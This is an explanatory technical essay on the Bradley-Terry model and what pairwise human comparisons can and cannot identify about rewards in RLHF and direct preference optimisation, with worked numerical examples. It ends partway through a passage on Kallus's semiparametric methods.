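# What the Bradley-Terry model allows and prevents in learning rewards from pairwise human comparisons

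## The Bradley-Terry model and what it means to identify a reward

The Bradley-Terry model is a statistical model that assigns a number to every option and makes the probability of choosing one option over another depend only on the difference between their numbers. Statisticians have used it for decades to rate chess players and sports teams, and to analyse wine tastings and journal citations. More recently it became the usual way to turn human judgements into a training signal for language models. Developers show people two responses to the same prompt, record which one they prefer, and train a second network, the reward model, to predict those choices. They then train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes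 the Bradley-Terry version as the canonical implementation of a reward model.

Reward here means a number that represents how good a person judges an option to be; the older literature calls it utility. An option may be a single response or a sequence of actions, such as a simulated robot's movements over two seconds. We can't observe rewards, only which of two options people prefer, so inferring rewards requires an assumption about how they produce choices. With a different assumption, the same choices would give different rewards.

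### The model and a worked example

For options i and j with rewards r_i and r_j, the model is

P(i preferred to j) = σ(r_i − r_j), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ is the logistic sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and passes through one half at z = 0, so that equal rewards make the choice a coin flip. A curve that turns a reward difference into a choice probability is a link function. (Statisticians usually give that name to the inverse curve, which runs from the probability back to the difference.) For the logistic sigmoid the inverse is simple. If p is the probability of preferring i to j, then

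log(p / (1 − p)) = r_i − r_j.

The left side is the log-odds of the choice, and under the Bradley-Terry model it equals the reward difference.

If three responses A, B and C have rewards 2, 1 and 0, then under the Bradley-Terry model people prefer A to B with probability σ(1) = 0.731, B to C with the same probability, and A to C with probability σ(2) = 0.881. The corresponding odds are 2.72 to 1, 2.72 to 1 and 7.39 to 1, and the last is the product of the other two. Every three options must satisfy this rule, so the probabilities for A against B and B against C determine the probability for A against C. With n options, there are n(n − 1)/2 pairwise probabilities but only n − 1 free parameters (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026, *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*), so for 100 options, 99 parameters determine all 4,950 probabilities.

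An older form of the model gives each option a positive strength s = e^r, so that P(i preferred to j) = s_i / (s_i + s_j). The strengths in the example are 7.39, 2.72 and 1. The reward is the logarithm of the strength. *Was the Rasch model Almost the Zermelo model?* reproduces a passage in which Bradley and Terry advise readers to judge differences on this logarithmic scale.

### Origins, and two routes to the logistic curve

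The psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed in 1927 that a person's impression of a stimulus varies from moment to moment, following a Gaussian distribution, and that the person picks whichever of two stimuli makes the stronger impression at the time. A year later the mathematician Ernst Zermelo published the logistic version, for chess tournaments in which the players had not all met equally often. According to Glickman's *Introductory note to 1928*, Zermelo simply asserted the formula, estimated the strengths by maximum likelihood when that method was still new, and tried it on the New York tournament of 1924. Hardly anyone followed up his work for about 25 years. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry arrived at the same model in 1952, apparently without knowing of Zermelo's paper, and Arpad Elo later built his chess ratings on the same basis.

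Most justifications for the Bradley-Terry model came after the model itself. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) collects about two dozen of them. Two of these matter most for human judgements.

In 1959, the psychologist R. Duncan Luce started from choices among more than two options. His choice axiom holds that the ratio between the probabilities of choosing two options does not depend on which other options are available. Suppose a person choosing among A, B and C picks them with probabilities 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. If C is removed, A and B keep the same ratio, so the probability of choosing A becomes 0.665 / (0.665 + 0.245) = 0.731. In general, if each option's strength s_i is its probability in the full set times the same positive constant, the probability of choosing i over j is s_i / (s_i + s_j).

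Fang and colleagues note that critics find the axiom too restrictive. In the standard counterexample, a commuter drives half the time and takes a red bus half the time, and then the bus company adds a blue bus that is identical except for its colour. If the commuter is indifferent between the buses, the axiom implies driving only a third of the time, although a real commuter would presumably still drive half the time. This objection applies to choices among three or more options. If the commuter faces only two options at a time, all three comparisons can come out even, and the Bradley-Terry model fits them. The axiom is therefore sufficient for the Bradley-Terry model of pairs, but somewhat stronger than the model requires.

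The other route keeps Thurstone's picture and changes the noise. A person's impression of option i is r_i plus a random error, and the person chooses the option with the higher impression. Let the errors be independent draws from a Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell curve that arises as the limit for the largest of many random quantities. The probability that the impression of i falls below x is then exp(−e^(−(x − r_i))). To find the chance that i wins, multiply the density of i's impression at x by the probability that j's impression lies below x, and integrate over all x. With the substitution u = e^(−x) this becomes

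P(i preferred to j) = ∫ e^(r_i) exp(−(e^(r_i) + e^(r_j)) u) du = e^(r_i) / (e^(r_i) + e^(r_j)),

with u running from 0 to infinity. Dividing top and bottom by e^(r_i) gives σ(r_i − r_j). If the noise is wider by a factor c, the same steps give σ((r_i − r_j)/c), so a unit of reward is really a unit of noise.

Hamilton and colleagues trace one reason for assuming Gumbel rather than Gaussian errors to work from 1967. If a sensation is the average of many small stimuli, the error tends to a Gaussian, and if it is the largest of them, the error usually tends to a Gumbel. This gives little reason to believe that someone comparing two essays responds to the largest stimulus. They add that the two models usually fit data very similarly in practice.

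The Bradley-Terry formula can also hold when each annotator's choices are deterministic. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) derives it for annotators who judge deterministically but with a personal bias, so all the randomness comes from which annotator receives the pair. Choice frequencies pooled over many annotators look the same whether individuals choose randomly or differ in their biases.

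### Fitting a reward model

The data are a list of comparisons, each with a preferred response y_w and a rejected response y_l to a prompt x. Maximum likelihood selects the rewards under which the recorded choices were most probable. If the comparisons are independent, this amounts to minimising the average of

−log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)).

The loss on a comparison is 0.313 when the reward model scores the preferred response one unit higher than the other, 0.693 when it scores them equally, and 1.313 when it scores the preferred response one unit lower. The gradient of this loss with respect to the reward difference has a magnitude equal to the probability the model assigned to the response the person rejected, which is 0.269 in the first case and 0.731 in the last. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that economists know this calculation as a binary logit model.

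The comparison graph, whose nodes are options and whose edges join the pairs that people compared, determines which rewards the data can relate to each other. If the graph has two parts with no edge between them, the data can't show how the rewards in one part compare with those in the other. Even if the graph is connected, finite data may not give finite estimates. If an option won all its comparisons, the likelihood keeps rising as its reward grows, so its reward has no finite best estimate. Lester Ford gave the exact condition for avoiding these problems in 1957, and Glickman restates it: however one divides the options into two groups, some option in the second group must have beaten some option in the first.

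The data used to train reward models for language models falls far short of this condition. Sun and colleagues compare it with data from a public arena that ranks language models against one another, which had more than 1.7 million comparisons for 130 models, or over 26,000 per model on average. A typical reward-modelling dataset has about N/2 comparisons for N responses, so each response appears only once and the comparison graph consists of separate edges. Developers therefore compute all rewards with one network instead of fitting a separate number for each response. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe the common design, a copy of the language model with an added layer that outputs a single number. The rewards of responses in different pairs are then connected only by how this network generalises from text to text, and no comparison checks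 that connection directly.

### The KL penalty and direct preference optimisation

In the second stage of RLHF the developers train the language model, which the literature calls the policy and writes π(y | x), the probability of response y to prompt x. A reward model is reliable only near the kind of responses that people compared. So the developers add a KL penalty, a cost for moving away from a reference model π_ref, which is usually the language model as it stood before this stage. The policy maximises

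average of r(x, y) − β × average of log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)),

with both averages over the policy's own responses. The second average is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two models, and β sets its price.

This problem has an exact solution:

π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. If the reference model gives A, B and C equal chances and β = 1, the best policy produces them with probabilities 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. One can also solve the equation for the reward:

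r(x, y) = β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x).

Computing Z(x) for a language model would mean summing over all possible responses. But it depends on the prompt alone, and the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the term cancels. Rafailov and colleagues put the remaining expression into the usual loss and obtained direct preference optimisation (DPO), which minimises the average of

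−log σ(β log(π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)) − β log(π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x))).

In the example, the three log-ratios are 0.69, −0.31 and −1.31. Each is 1.31 less than the corresponding reward (2, 1 and 0), so the gaps between them are the same as the gaps between the rewards.

DPO therefore needs no separate reward model and no reinforcement learning. Rafailov and colleagues used GPT-4 to judge summaries of forum posts against human-written references. DPO's summaries won about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for reinforcement learning on a learned reward. But DPO uses the same likelihood as before, with the reward written in terms of the policy, so it cannot learn anything from pairwise comparisons that a reward model could not.

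### Truth, identification and the number of comparisons

Identification concerns what we could learn from unlimited data of a given kind if the model were true. Suppose an unlimited number of people compare A with B and B with C, but nobody compares A with C. If people prefer A to B with frequency 0.731, and B to C with the same frequency, the log-odds are 1 for each pair. Under the Bradley-Terry model, these log-odds equal the differences in reward, so we can determine all three rewards up to a shared additive constant, including the gap of 2 between A and C. If we knew only which option the majority preferred in each pair, we could determine the order of the rewards but not the size of the gaps.

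Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only needs to order responses correctly. That is true for picking the best of several responses. But RLHF as developers practise it uses a KL penalty, and the exact solution then depends on the exponential of the reward, so the gaps between rewards also matter. For example, doubling the three rewards from 2, 1 and 0 to 4, 2 and 0 preserves their order but raises A's share from 0.665 to 0.867.

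Whether people choose as the Bradley-Terry model prescribes is an empirical question, and the model is misspecified when they do not. For example, people might prefer A to B, B to C, and A to C, each with probability 0.731. No three rewards can reproduce these probabilities, because the model requires the log-odds of A over C to equal the sum of the log-odds of A over B and B over C, and here all three are 1. If the data only compare A with B and B with C, the model fits them perfectly but predicts 0.881 for A over C. With equal numbers of all three comparisons, maximum likelihood gives reward gaps of about 0.68 between A and B and between B and C. The resulting predictions are all wrong, at 0.665 for each of those pairs and 0.797 for A over C. A different mix of comparisons would change these estimates.

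In an early study, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained game-playing agents and simulated robots on people's choices between clips of one to two seconds. They modified the plain sigmoid by assuming a 10% chance that the person answers at random, reasoning that human error does not vanish as the reward difference becomes extreme. This changes the probability to 0.9σ(r_i − r_j) + 0.05, which lowers the probability of choosing A over C from 0.881 to 0.843 and caps every choice probability at 0.95. Cyclic preferences, in which people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, would be a more serious problem, because no change to the curve can account for them.

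DPO can fail even when people's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly. Its derivation assumes that the policy can represent any distribution over responses. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) gives an example where this assumption is false. Three responses have rewards 2, 3 and 1. The policy has one parameter, θ, and gives the responses probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1. The reference model has θ = 0. In this policy, raising the first response above the third pushes the second below the third. If nearly all the comparisons are between the first and third responses, DPO fits that pair by raising θ. The policy then prefers the first response to the second, even though the second has the higher reward, and its average reward falls below the reference model's. Unlimited clean data would not prevent this. The example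 is tiny, but large language models also have far fewer parameters than possible responses, so they cannot represent every distribution either.

Sample complexity is the number of comparisons needed to reach a stated accuracy, however the pairs arise, and query complexity is the number needed when the learner can choose which pairs to ask about. If people compare A with B 100 times and the estimated gap is 1, its standard error is about 0.23, and halving that error takes 400 comparisons in total. A small standard error isn't evidence that the model is true. In the example where people prefer A to C only 0.731 of the time, the gap between A and C estimated from a dataset without the A–C pair would converge to 2 at the usual speed, with shrinking error bars, even though the log-odds of people's actual choices between A and C are 1.

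## What unlimited comparisons determine when the model is true

Suppose the Bradley-Terry model is true and so many people have compared certain pairs that we know each pair's choice probability exactly. The log-odds then give the reward difference in each compared pair. We can find the reward difference between any two options connected by a path through the comparison graph by adding the differences along that path, just as we added the gaps between A and B and between B and C earlier to get the gap between A and C.

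Unlimited comparisons determine only the reward differences within each connected part of the comparison graph. Suppose two sets of rewards, r and r′, give the same probability for every compared pair. The sigmoid is strictly increasing, so r_i − r_j = r′_i − r′_j for each of these pairs, and therefore r′_i − r_i = r′_j − r_j. The amount by which r′ exceeds r is thus the same for both options in every compared pair, and so the same throughout each connected part. Conversely, adding a constant to all the rewards in one part changes no difference within it. With n options in c connected parts, the data determine n − c independent reward differences and leave c constants free.

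For example, suppose people compare only three pairs, preferring A to B and B to C with probability 0.731 each, and D to E with probability 0.881. Rewards of 2, 1 and 0 for A, B and C, and 2 and 0 for D and E, fit these data perfectly. So do the same rewards for A, B and C with 12 and 10 for D and E. A and D are equally good under the first set of rewards, but D would beat A almost every time under the second. More comparisons of the same three pairs could never distinguish the two sets, but comparing A with D would.

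Wu, Junker and Niezink (2022), in *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models*, relate this to Ford's condition for a finite estimate. If an arrow runs from i to j whenever i has beaten j at least once, Ford's condition holds if one can follow arrows from every option to every other. When rewards are finite, every choice probability lies strictly between 0 and 1, so with enough comparisons each option in a compared pair wins sometimes and arrows run both ways. Ford's condition then holds exactly when the graph of compared pairs is connected. Wu and colleagues prove that the maximum likelihood estimates converge to the true rewards as the number of people grows, once a convention has removed the free constant.

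The usual conventions are to set one option's reward to zero or to make all the rewards sum to zero. Neither adds information, but the choice affects the standard errors of the individual rewards. Wu and colleagues show that the sum-to-zero convention gives the smallest total variance, and that a badly chosen reference option can add its uncertainty to every other option's estimate. The standard error of a reward difference is the same under both conventions.

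The calculation along a path needs accurate probabilities, especially when preferences are strong. *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* (2024) gives the formula for an uncompared pair i and j that are both linked to k:

p_ij = p_ik p_kj / (p_ik p_kj + (1 − p_ik)(1 − p_kj)).

Suppose people prefer k to j 2% of the time. If they prefer i to k 98.01% of the time, the formula gives about a 50% chance that they prefer i to j. If they prefer i to k 99.99% of the time, it gives about 99.5%. An error of about two percentage points in a compared pair can therefore move the result for an uncompared pair from about 50% to nearly 100%.

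### Each prompt has its own constant

Developers normally show people two responses to the same prompt. Because no comparison then links responses to different prompts, r(x, y) and r(x, y) + f(x) fit the data equally well for any function f of the prompt. Rafailov and colleagues call two such rewards equivalent and prove that they give the same choice probabilities and the same optimal policy under a KL penalty.

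The exact solution in the previous section shows why adding f(x) to the reward leaves the best policy unchanged. The addition multiplies e^(r(x, y)/β) by the same factor for every response to the prompt, and it multiplies Z(x) by that factor too, so the factor cancels. For example, suppose three responses have rewards 2, 1 and 0, β = 1, and the reference model gives them equal probability. The best policy produces them with probabilities 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, both before and after we add 10 to each reward. The average reward over many prompts changes by the same amount for every policy, provided that the policy doesn't influence which prompts arrive. We can therefore compare two policies' average rewards on the same prompts, even though neither average is meaningful alone.

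Even unlimited comparisons between responses to the same question do not determine the responses' absolute scores. Suppose the responses to an easy question have true rewards 2, 1 and 0, and those to a hard question have −1, −2 and −3. The gaps are the same, so people choose with the same probabilities for both questions. A reward model that scores the easy question's responses correctly but assigns 3, 2 and 1 to the hard question's responses therefore has exactly the same loss as one that assigns the true rewards. If a developer keeps every response that scores above 1.5 as a training example, the true rewards would lead them to keep only the best answer to the easy question. With the learned rewards, they would keep three responses, two of which are worse than every answer to the easy question. The same problem affects an assistant that declines to answer when its best candidate scores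 below a fixed level, or a developer who looks for low scores to find prompts that a model handles badly.

Normalising the scores doesn't help. Rafailov and colleagues note that earlier projects shifted the rewards to average zero for each prompt, which turns both sets of rewards in the example into 1, 0 and −1. DPO has a convention built in. The policy's probabilities must sum to one, so the implied reward β log(π/π_ref) has to satisfy

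Σ π_ref(y | x) e^(r(x, y)/β) = 1

for each prompt. With an even-handed reference model and β = 1, the responses to both questions get 0.69, −0.31 and −1.31, although the best answer to the hard question is worse than the worst answer to the easy one.

Comparisons across prompts would supply the missing differences. If the responses to each of m prompts already form a connected graph, m − 1 comparisons that link all the prompts leave only one constant undetermined for the whole dataset. Sun and colleagues tested cross-prompt comparisons in simulation, using 40,000 labels from an existing reward model. Reward models trained on pairs from different prompts were better at picking the best of 500 responses than those trained on same-prompt pairs, especially when the two responses to a prompt were of similar quality.

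That test only ranks responses to one prompt at a time, so the constants can't explain the gain. Sun and colleagues attribute it to the larger reward differences between responses to different prompts, which lead to fewer labelling errors. I'm cautious about expecting the same from people. A reward model puts all texts on one scale by construction, but it's unclear what someone means when they say a good recipe is better than a fair summary of a court case.

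### What the network fills in

In a typical dataset, each response appears in only one pair, so a different constant could be added to both rewards in each pair without changing the predicted preferences. The comparisons don't determine these constants, so they depend on how the network generalises.

The simplest case is a reward that is a weighted sum of features. The Bradley-Terry model is then an ordinary logistic regression on the differences between the two responses' features, a version that Sun and colleagues trace to 1973. Suppose the features are the accuracy of the response, its length and the difficulty of the prompt. Enough varied pairs determine the weights on accuracy and length, and these weights give the reward difference between any two responses to the same prompt, even if no path of comparisons connects them. But the difficulty of the prompt is the same for both responses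 in a pair, so it drops out of every comparison and the data don't determine its weight. Training leaves this weight where it started, unless a penalty on large weights shrinks it towards zero. In a neural network, the features of prompt and response mix, and f(x) becomes a by-product of what the network learned about differences between responses to the same prompt.

Sun and colleagues prove that a neural reward model can recover the true reward up to an additive constant as the number of comparisons grows. They assume that the reward is a smooth function of a known numerical representation of the prompt and response, and that extreme choice probabilities are rare. Smoothness makes up for pairs that nobody compared, because similar texts must have similar rewards and so a comparison of one pair is informative about others. The guarantee covers only the kinds of pairs that people compared.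 If the two responses always share a prompt, adding a smooth function of the prompt to the reward changes none of the predictions that the theorem bounds, so the "additive constant" can still differ between prompts. Accuracy on same-prompt comparisons is therefore no evidence that a reward model correctly ranks answers to different prompts.

### The scale of the reward and the KL penalty

The model as written so far also fixes the unit of reward by assumption. Suppose that people actually choose according to

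P(i preferred to j) = σ(a(r_i − r_j)),

where a is a positive number that measures how sharply they distinguish between options. Then the log-odds equal a(r_i − r_j), and the data determine only this product. Rewards of 2, 1 and 0 with a = 1 give the same choices as rewards of 4, 2 and 0 with a = 0.5. Setting a = 1 is a convention.

In the KL-penalised policy, the reward appears only in the ratio r/β, so multiplying all rewards by a number has the same effect as dividing β by that number. In the earlier example, lowering β from 1 to 0.5 raises A's share to 0.867, just as doubling the rewards did, and doubling both the rewards and β leaves the share unchanged. The unknown scale is therefore harmless as long as developers choose β by trying several values and inspecting the resulting policies.

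Carrying a value of β over from one dataset to another can do harm. Sun and colleagues simulated annotators with an ability parameter a between 0.5 and 10, corresponding to error rates from 38% down to 5%, and regard this range as realistic for people. With the same true rewards, an exact fit to the most accurate of these annotators would give reward differences 20 times as large as an exact fit to the least accurate. The same β would then allow the policy to move much further from the reference model because the labels were cleaner. High agreement among annotators can't determine the scale of the rewards either, because agreement depends on both the annotators' ability and how far apart the responses are, as Sun and colleagues point out.

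All of this assumes that a is the same for every pair. If a varies between pairs, the comparisons may no longer determine even the ratios between reward differences.

### Why perfect choices reveal less than noisy ones

With unlimited data, annotators who sometimes make mistakes can provide better data than annotators who never do. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) determines which rewards remain possible after unlimited data of various kinds. It shows that comparisons with Bradley-Terry noise of known steepness leave less ambiguity than comparisons without noise. Its theorems concern sequences of actions, where the step rewards raise further questions, but the reason is simple for single options.

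If A, B and C have rewards of 2, 1 and 0, noisy annotators prefer A to B 73.1% of the time. If B's reward is 1.9 instead, they prefer A to B 52.5% of the time, so the error rate shows the size of the gap. Error-free annotators prefer A to B and B to C every time in both cases, so their choices show only the order of the rewards.

Skalse and colleagues offer a test of whether the lost information matters: a kind of data is sufficient for a purpose if any two rewards that produce the same data also lead to the same result. The order of the rewards is sufficient for picking the best of several responses but not for determining a KL-penalised policy. With β = 1 and a reference model that gives the three responses equal probability, rewards of 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, while rewards of 2, 1.9 and 0 give 0.490, 0.444 and 0.066. The order is also insufficient when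 outcomes are uncertain, a case that *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) uses as motivation. A coin flip between A and C has an average reward of 1. Getting B for certain is worth the same if B's reward is 1, but nearly twice as much if it is 1.9.

The advantage of noisy choices depends on the kind of noise. If annotators chose the worse option 10% of the time in every pair, regardless of the gap in reward, we could not infer the size of the gap from their error rates. Skalse and colleagues stress that their result relies on the exact form of the noise and on infinite data. With few comparisons, noise also makes it harder to learn even the order of the options.

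A single choice conveys only the direction of a preference, so measuring how often people choose each option takes repeated choices on the same pair. Where people compare each pair only once, the reward model must infer the strength of a preference from other comparisons that it treats as similar. Kaufmann and colleagues, who write that binary choices convey only direction, propose adding evidence of strength, such as how quickly the annotator answered. In simulations with artificial response times, their method matched the standard Bradley-Terry fit with 61–83% of the data.

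With only one label per pair, the observed frequency is always 0 or 1, so noisy data also look noiseless. A network flexible enough to fit every label can keep lowering the loss by widening the gap in reward between the preferred and rejected responses. As the gap grows from 1 to 2 to 4, the loss falls from 0.313 to 0.127 to 0.018. The scale of the learned reward may then depend on when the developers stop training, or on how strongly they penalise large rewards, as well as on how often people err.

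### Several minimisers of the DPO loss

A constant cancels in the policy only if all responses to a prompt share it. If the responses to a prompt fall into several unconnected parts, each part has its own constant, and these do not cancel. *Energy-Based Preference Model Offers Better Offline Alignment than the Bradley-Terry Preference Model* (Hong, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) argues that this undermines the claimed equivalence between DPO and KL-penalised reward maximisation. The equivalence requires the implied reward to equal the true reward plus one constant per prompt. If the DPO loss has several minimisers, at most one of them meets this requirement.

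They show that the minimiser is never unique if the pairs leave out even one response. In the example with three responses, let the true rewards of A, B and C again be 2, 1 and 0, with β = 1 and equal reference probabilities, and let people compare only A with B, without limit. The DPO loss then depends only on the ratio of the policy's probability for A to its probability for B, and it is lowest when this ratio is 2.72. Any policy with this ratio minimises the loss, whatever probability t strictly between 0 and 1 it gives C. The best policy has t = 0.090, but a policy with t = 0.9 has the same loss and produces C, the worst response, nine times out of ten. Its average reward minus the KL penalty is −0.54, compared with 1.31 for the best policy and 1 for the reference model.

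Here the policy has enough freedom to fit the comparisons in many ways, whereas in the failure that Gopalan and colleagues describe, it has too few parameters to fit them properly. In practice, the starting point and the way the network generalises determine which minimiser training reaches. Since people see only a few of the possible responses to any prompt, these two factors determine the probabilities the policy gives to nearly all of them.

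I don't think the problem is specific to DPO. A separate reward model trained on the same comparisons would have no data about C's reward either, and training would then optimise the policy against whatever score the reward model happened to give C. Developers who train in two stages can sample from the new policy, notice that it produces C, and ask people to compare C with A or B. Repeated DPO on fresh samples allows the same correction.

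Hong and colleagues found signs of the problem in real training. They took responses written for other prompts, which almost nobody would prefer, and checked the rewards that a DPO-trained model implied for them. These rewards were not substantially lower than those of the rejected responses, though they should have been far lower.

Their remedy is to model a different kind of choice. Let p(y | x) be the probability that people would judge y the best of all possible responses to x, and assume

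p(y | x) = e^(r(x, y)) / Σ e^(r(x, y′)),

where the sum runs over every possible response y′. Because every response enters the same sum, exact knowledge of p would fix all reward differences among the responses with positive probability, leaving one constant per prompt. Hong and colleagues assume that only finitely many responses could ever be judged best and that the rewards of all others tend to minus infinity. They prove that the maximum likelihood solution is then unique and coincides with the best KL-penalised policy.

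Nobody can collect such choices or compute the sum, so they approximate both with a loss called Energy Preference Alignment (EPA). For each comparison it is

−log [e^(r(x, y_w)) / (e^(r(x, y_w)) + e^(r(x, y_l)) + Σ e^(r(x, y_m)))],

where r is the reward that the policy implies and the y_m are responses taken from other prompts in the same training batch. Without these mismatched responses the formula reduces to the DPO loss. In effect, the method adds comparisons that no person made, on the assumption that an answer to a different question is a bad answer. This is a reasonable assumption, but it is new information and does not come from a better use of the original comparisons. It also says little about plausible responses that happen to be missing from the data.

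Hong and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter Mistral model on preferences labelled by GPT-4, and measured how often GPT-4-turbo preferred the model's answers to its own, correcting for length. EPA with two mismatched responses per comparison won 19.2% of the time, against 17.4% for DPO. With six it won only 16.6%, although the theory suggests that more should give a better approximation. Adding mismatched responses helped more when each preferred response came with three rejected ones, raising the win rate from 17.3% to between 21.3% and 24.5%. But adding a constant margin to the DPO loss gave 22.3%, more than plain EPA achieved on the same pairs, and adding it to EPA gave 23.0%. The experiments suggest that mismatched responses can be useful in training, but they don't establish that a unique minimiser is the reason.

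## How much of the recovered reward comes from the assumed sigmoid

Every reward difference so far came from turning a choice probability into log-odds, and that step is right only if the link function is the logistic sigmoid. Another curve would turn the same probabilities into other differences. The main alternative is Thurstone's normal curve, which replaces the Gumbel noise with Gaussian noise:

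P(i preferred to j) = Φ(r_i − r_j),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z.

The biased annotators that Sun and colleagues describe would produce this curve if the difference between their biases for two responses were Gaussian instead of logistic. That account of judgement therefore gives no reason to prefer either curve.

### The logistic and normal curves compared

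The table converts five choice probabilities into reward differences under each curve. The unit is arbitrary, so both columns start at 1.

| How often people prefer the better response | Difference, logistic curve | Difference, normal curve |
|---|---|---|
| 73.1% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 88.1% | 2.00 | 1.91 |
| 95.3% | 3.00 | 2.71 |
| 98.2% | 4.00 | 3.40 |
| 99.3% | 5.00 | 4.02 |

The columns hardly differ up to about 90%. Beyond that, the normal curve approaches 1 much faster, so a smaller reward difference is enough to explain a near-unanimous preference.

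The choice of curve can change which model we prefer. Suppose people prefer a good answer to a weak one 73.1% of the time, and an excellent answer to the weak one 99.3% of the time. One model always gives the good answer. Another gives the excellent answer 22% of the time and the weak one otherwise. Set the weak answer's reward to 0 and the good answer's to 1, so the first model's average reward is 1. Under the logistic curve, the excellent answer's reward is 5, and the second model ranks higher with an average of 0.22 × 5 = 1.10. Under the normal curve, the excellent answer's reward is 4.02, and the second model's average falls to 0.22 × 4.02 = 0.88. The two curves rank the models differently whenever the second model's chance of giving the excellent answer is between 20% and about 25%.

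A KL-penalised policy depends on the exponential of the reward difference, which magnifies the disagreement between the two curves. If β is one unit of the table and the reference model gives the excellent and weak answers equal probability, the best policy produces the excellent answer 148 times as often as the weak one under the logistic curve and 55 times as often under the normal curve.

Comparisons can in principle show which curve is right, because the curves give different probabilities for pairs further apart. If people prefer A to B 73.1% of the time and B to C 73.1% of the time, the logistic curve predicts that they prefer A to C 88.1% of the time, while the normal curve predicts 89.1%. Even if we knew the two adjacent probabilities exactly, a test at the 5% level would need roughly 8,000 comparisons of A with C to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Stronger preferences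 reduce the number of comparisons needed. If the adjacent probabilities are both 90%, the predictions are 98.8% and 99.5%, and about 1,500 comparisons would be enough.

But careless answers affect near-unanimous pairs most. If annotators with a normal curve answered at random 1.6% of the time, and the adjacent pairs still came out at 90%, the predicted rate for the outer pair would fall to 98.8%, the same as for careful annotators with a logistic curve. So the two models can fit ordinary data about equally well, as Hamilton and colleagues observe, and still give estimates of a large reward difference that are a fifth apart.

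### What we can learn without knowing the curve

Suppose we assume only that

P(i preferred to j) = F(r_i − r_j),

where F is some strictly increasing curve that passes through one half at zero and is the same for every pair. A probability above one half then shows which response is better. If people prefer A to B more often than they prefer C to D, the difference between A and B is the larger one. Neither conclusion requires the shape of F.

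With enough responses, the order of the differences in reward also determines their ratios. Suppose we find six responses, each preferred to the next 73.1% of the time. The five steps in reward are equal whatever the curve, so the first response exceeds the last by five steps. We can then measure the curve by asking people to compare the first response with the last. They would prefer the first 99.3% of the time if the curve is logistic and 99.9% of the time if it is normal.

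With only a few responses, we can't recover the relative sizes of the reward differences without assuming a curve such as the sigmoid. If people prefer A to B 73.1% of the time, B to C 60% and A to C 80.3%, the Bradley-Terry model fits perfectly, and the reward difference between A and B comes out about 2.5 times the difference between B and C. But other increasing curves fit the same three probabilities with any positive differences, provided that the first is larger than the second, whether 1.01 times or 100 times as large.

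Kallus (2025), in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, proves that sufficiently varied comparisons remove this freedom. Suppose two rewards, r and r′, both fit the choices, each with its own curve. They must put the differences in the same order, so every difference in r is some increasing function m of the corresponding difference in r′. Among three responses to one prompt, the difference between the first and the third is the sum of the other two, so

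m(u) + m(v) = m(u + v).

If the reward differences that occur fill an interval around zero, the only increasing functions with this property are straight lines through the origin. The two rewards can then differ only by a positive factor and a constant for each prompt.

The proof needs at least three possible responses per prompt. For every difference u in the range and every small v, some prompt must have three responses whose rewards differ by u and v, and all three pairs must be able to appear in the data. A typical dataset has only two responses per prompt, so the network has to fill in the missing comparisons by generalising from other prompts. The proof also fails without the assumption of a common curve.

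### Training a policy with an unknown curve

Kallus wants a good policy and treats the reward as a means to it. The policy maximises average reward while its average divergence from the reference model stays within a fixed limit, which replaces the KL penalty with a chosen β. The best policy has the same exponential form as before, but the limit now determines β, so the unknown overall scale of the reward no longer matters.

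DPO's expression for the reward still applies, but β now becomes part of the unknown curve. This leaves

P(y_1 preferred to y_0) = Ψ(t), with t = log(π(y_1 | x) / π_ref(y_1 | x)) − log(π(y_0 | x) / π_ref(y_0 | x)),

where Ψ is some increasing curve. Econometricians call this a single-index model, because the prompt and both responses affect the choice only through the one number t. DPO is the special case in which Ψ is a logistic sigmoid of known steepness.

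Kallus proposes several ways to fit the policy. The profiled method finds, for each candidate policy, the increasing curve that best fits the choices. To do this, it sorts the comparisons by t and merges neighboring groups wherever the one with the lower t has the higher win rate. It scores the policy by the likelihood of the choices under that curve. Kallus proves that the fitted policy converges to the best one as the data grow, but gives no rate.

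The orthogonalised method estimates the win rate at each t by averaging the outcomes of other comparisons with a similar t. An error in the estimated curve affects the policy only to second order, so a rough estimate is enough. For policy classes of limited complexity, the policy's error is roughly proportional to 1/√n for n comparisons. The method can't distinguish a policy from its mirror image, which prefers the worse responses, so one has to check after training that t rises with the actual choices.

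The ranking method fits t so that it is higher in comparisons that y_1 won than in those it lost. In practice this changes the DPO loss only slightly. DPO averages −log σ(s_i), with its own β inside the sigmoid, where s_i is the value of t in comparison i with the preferred response put first. The ranking method averages −log σ(s_i + s_j) over all pairs of comparisons i and j. Its guarantee is weaker than the orthogonalised method's, and it covers an exact ranking criterion that gradient descent can't optimise. For one family of flexible policies, halving the guaranteed error takes 16 times as many comparisons with the orthogonalised method and about 4,000 times as many with the ranking method.

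Kallus tested the methods on simulated choices from the curve

½σ(4(u − s)) + ½σ(4(u + s)),

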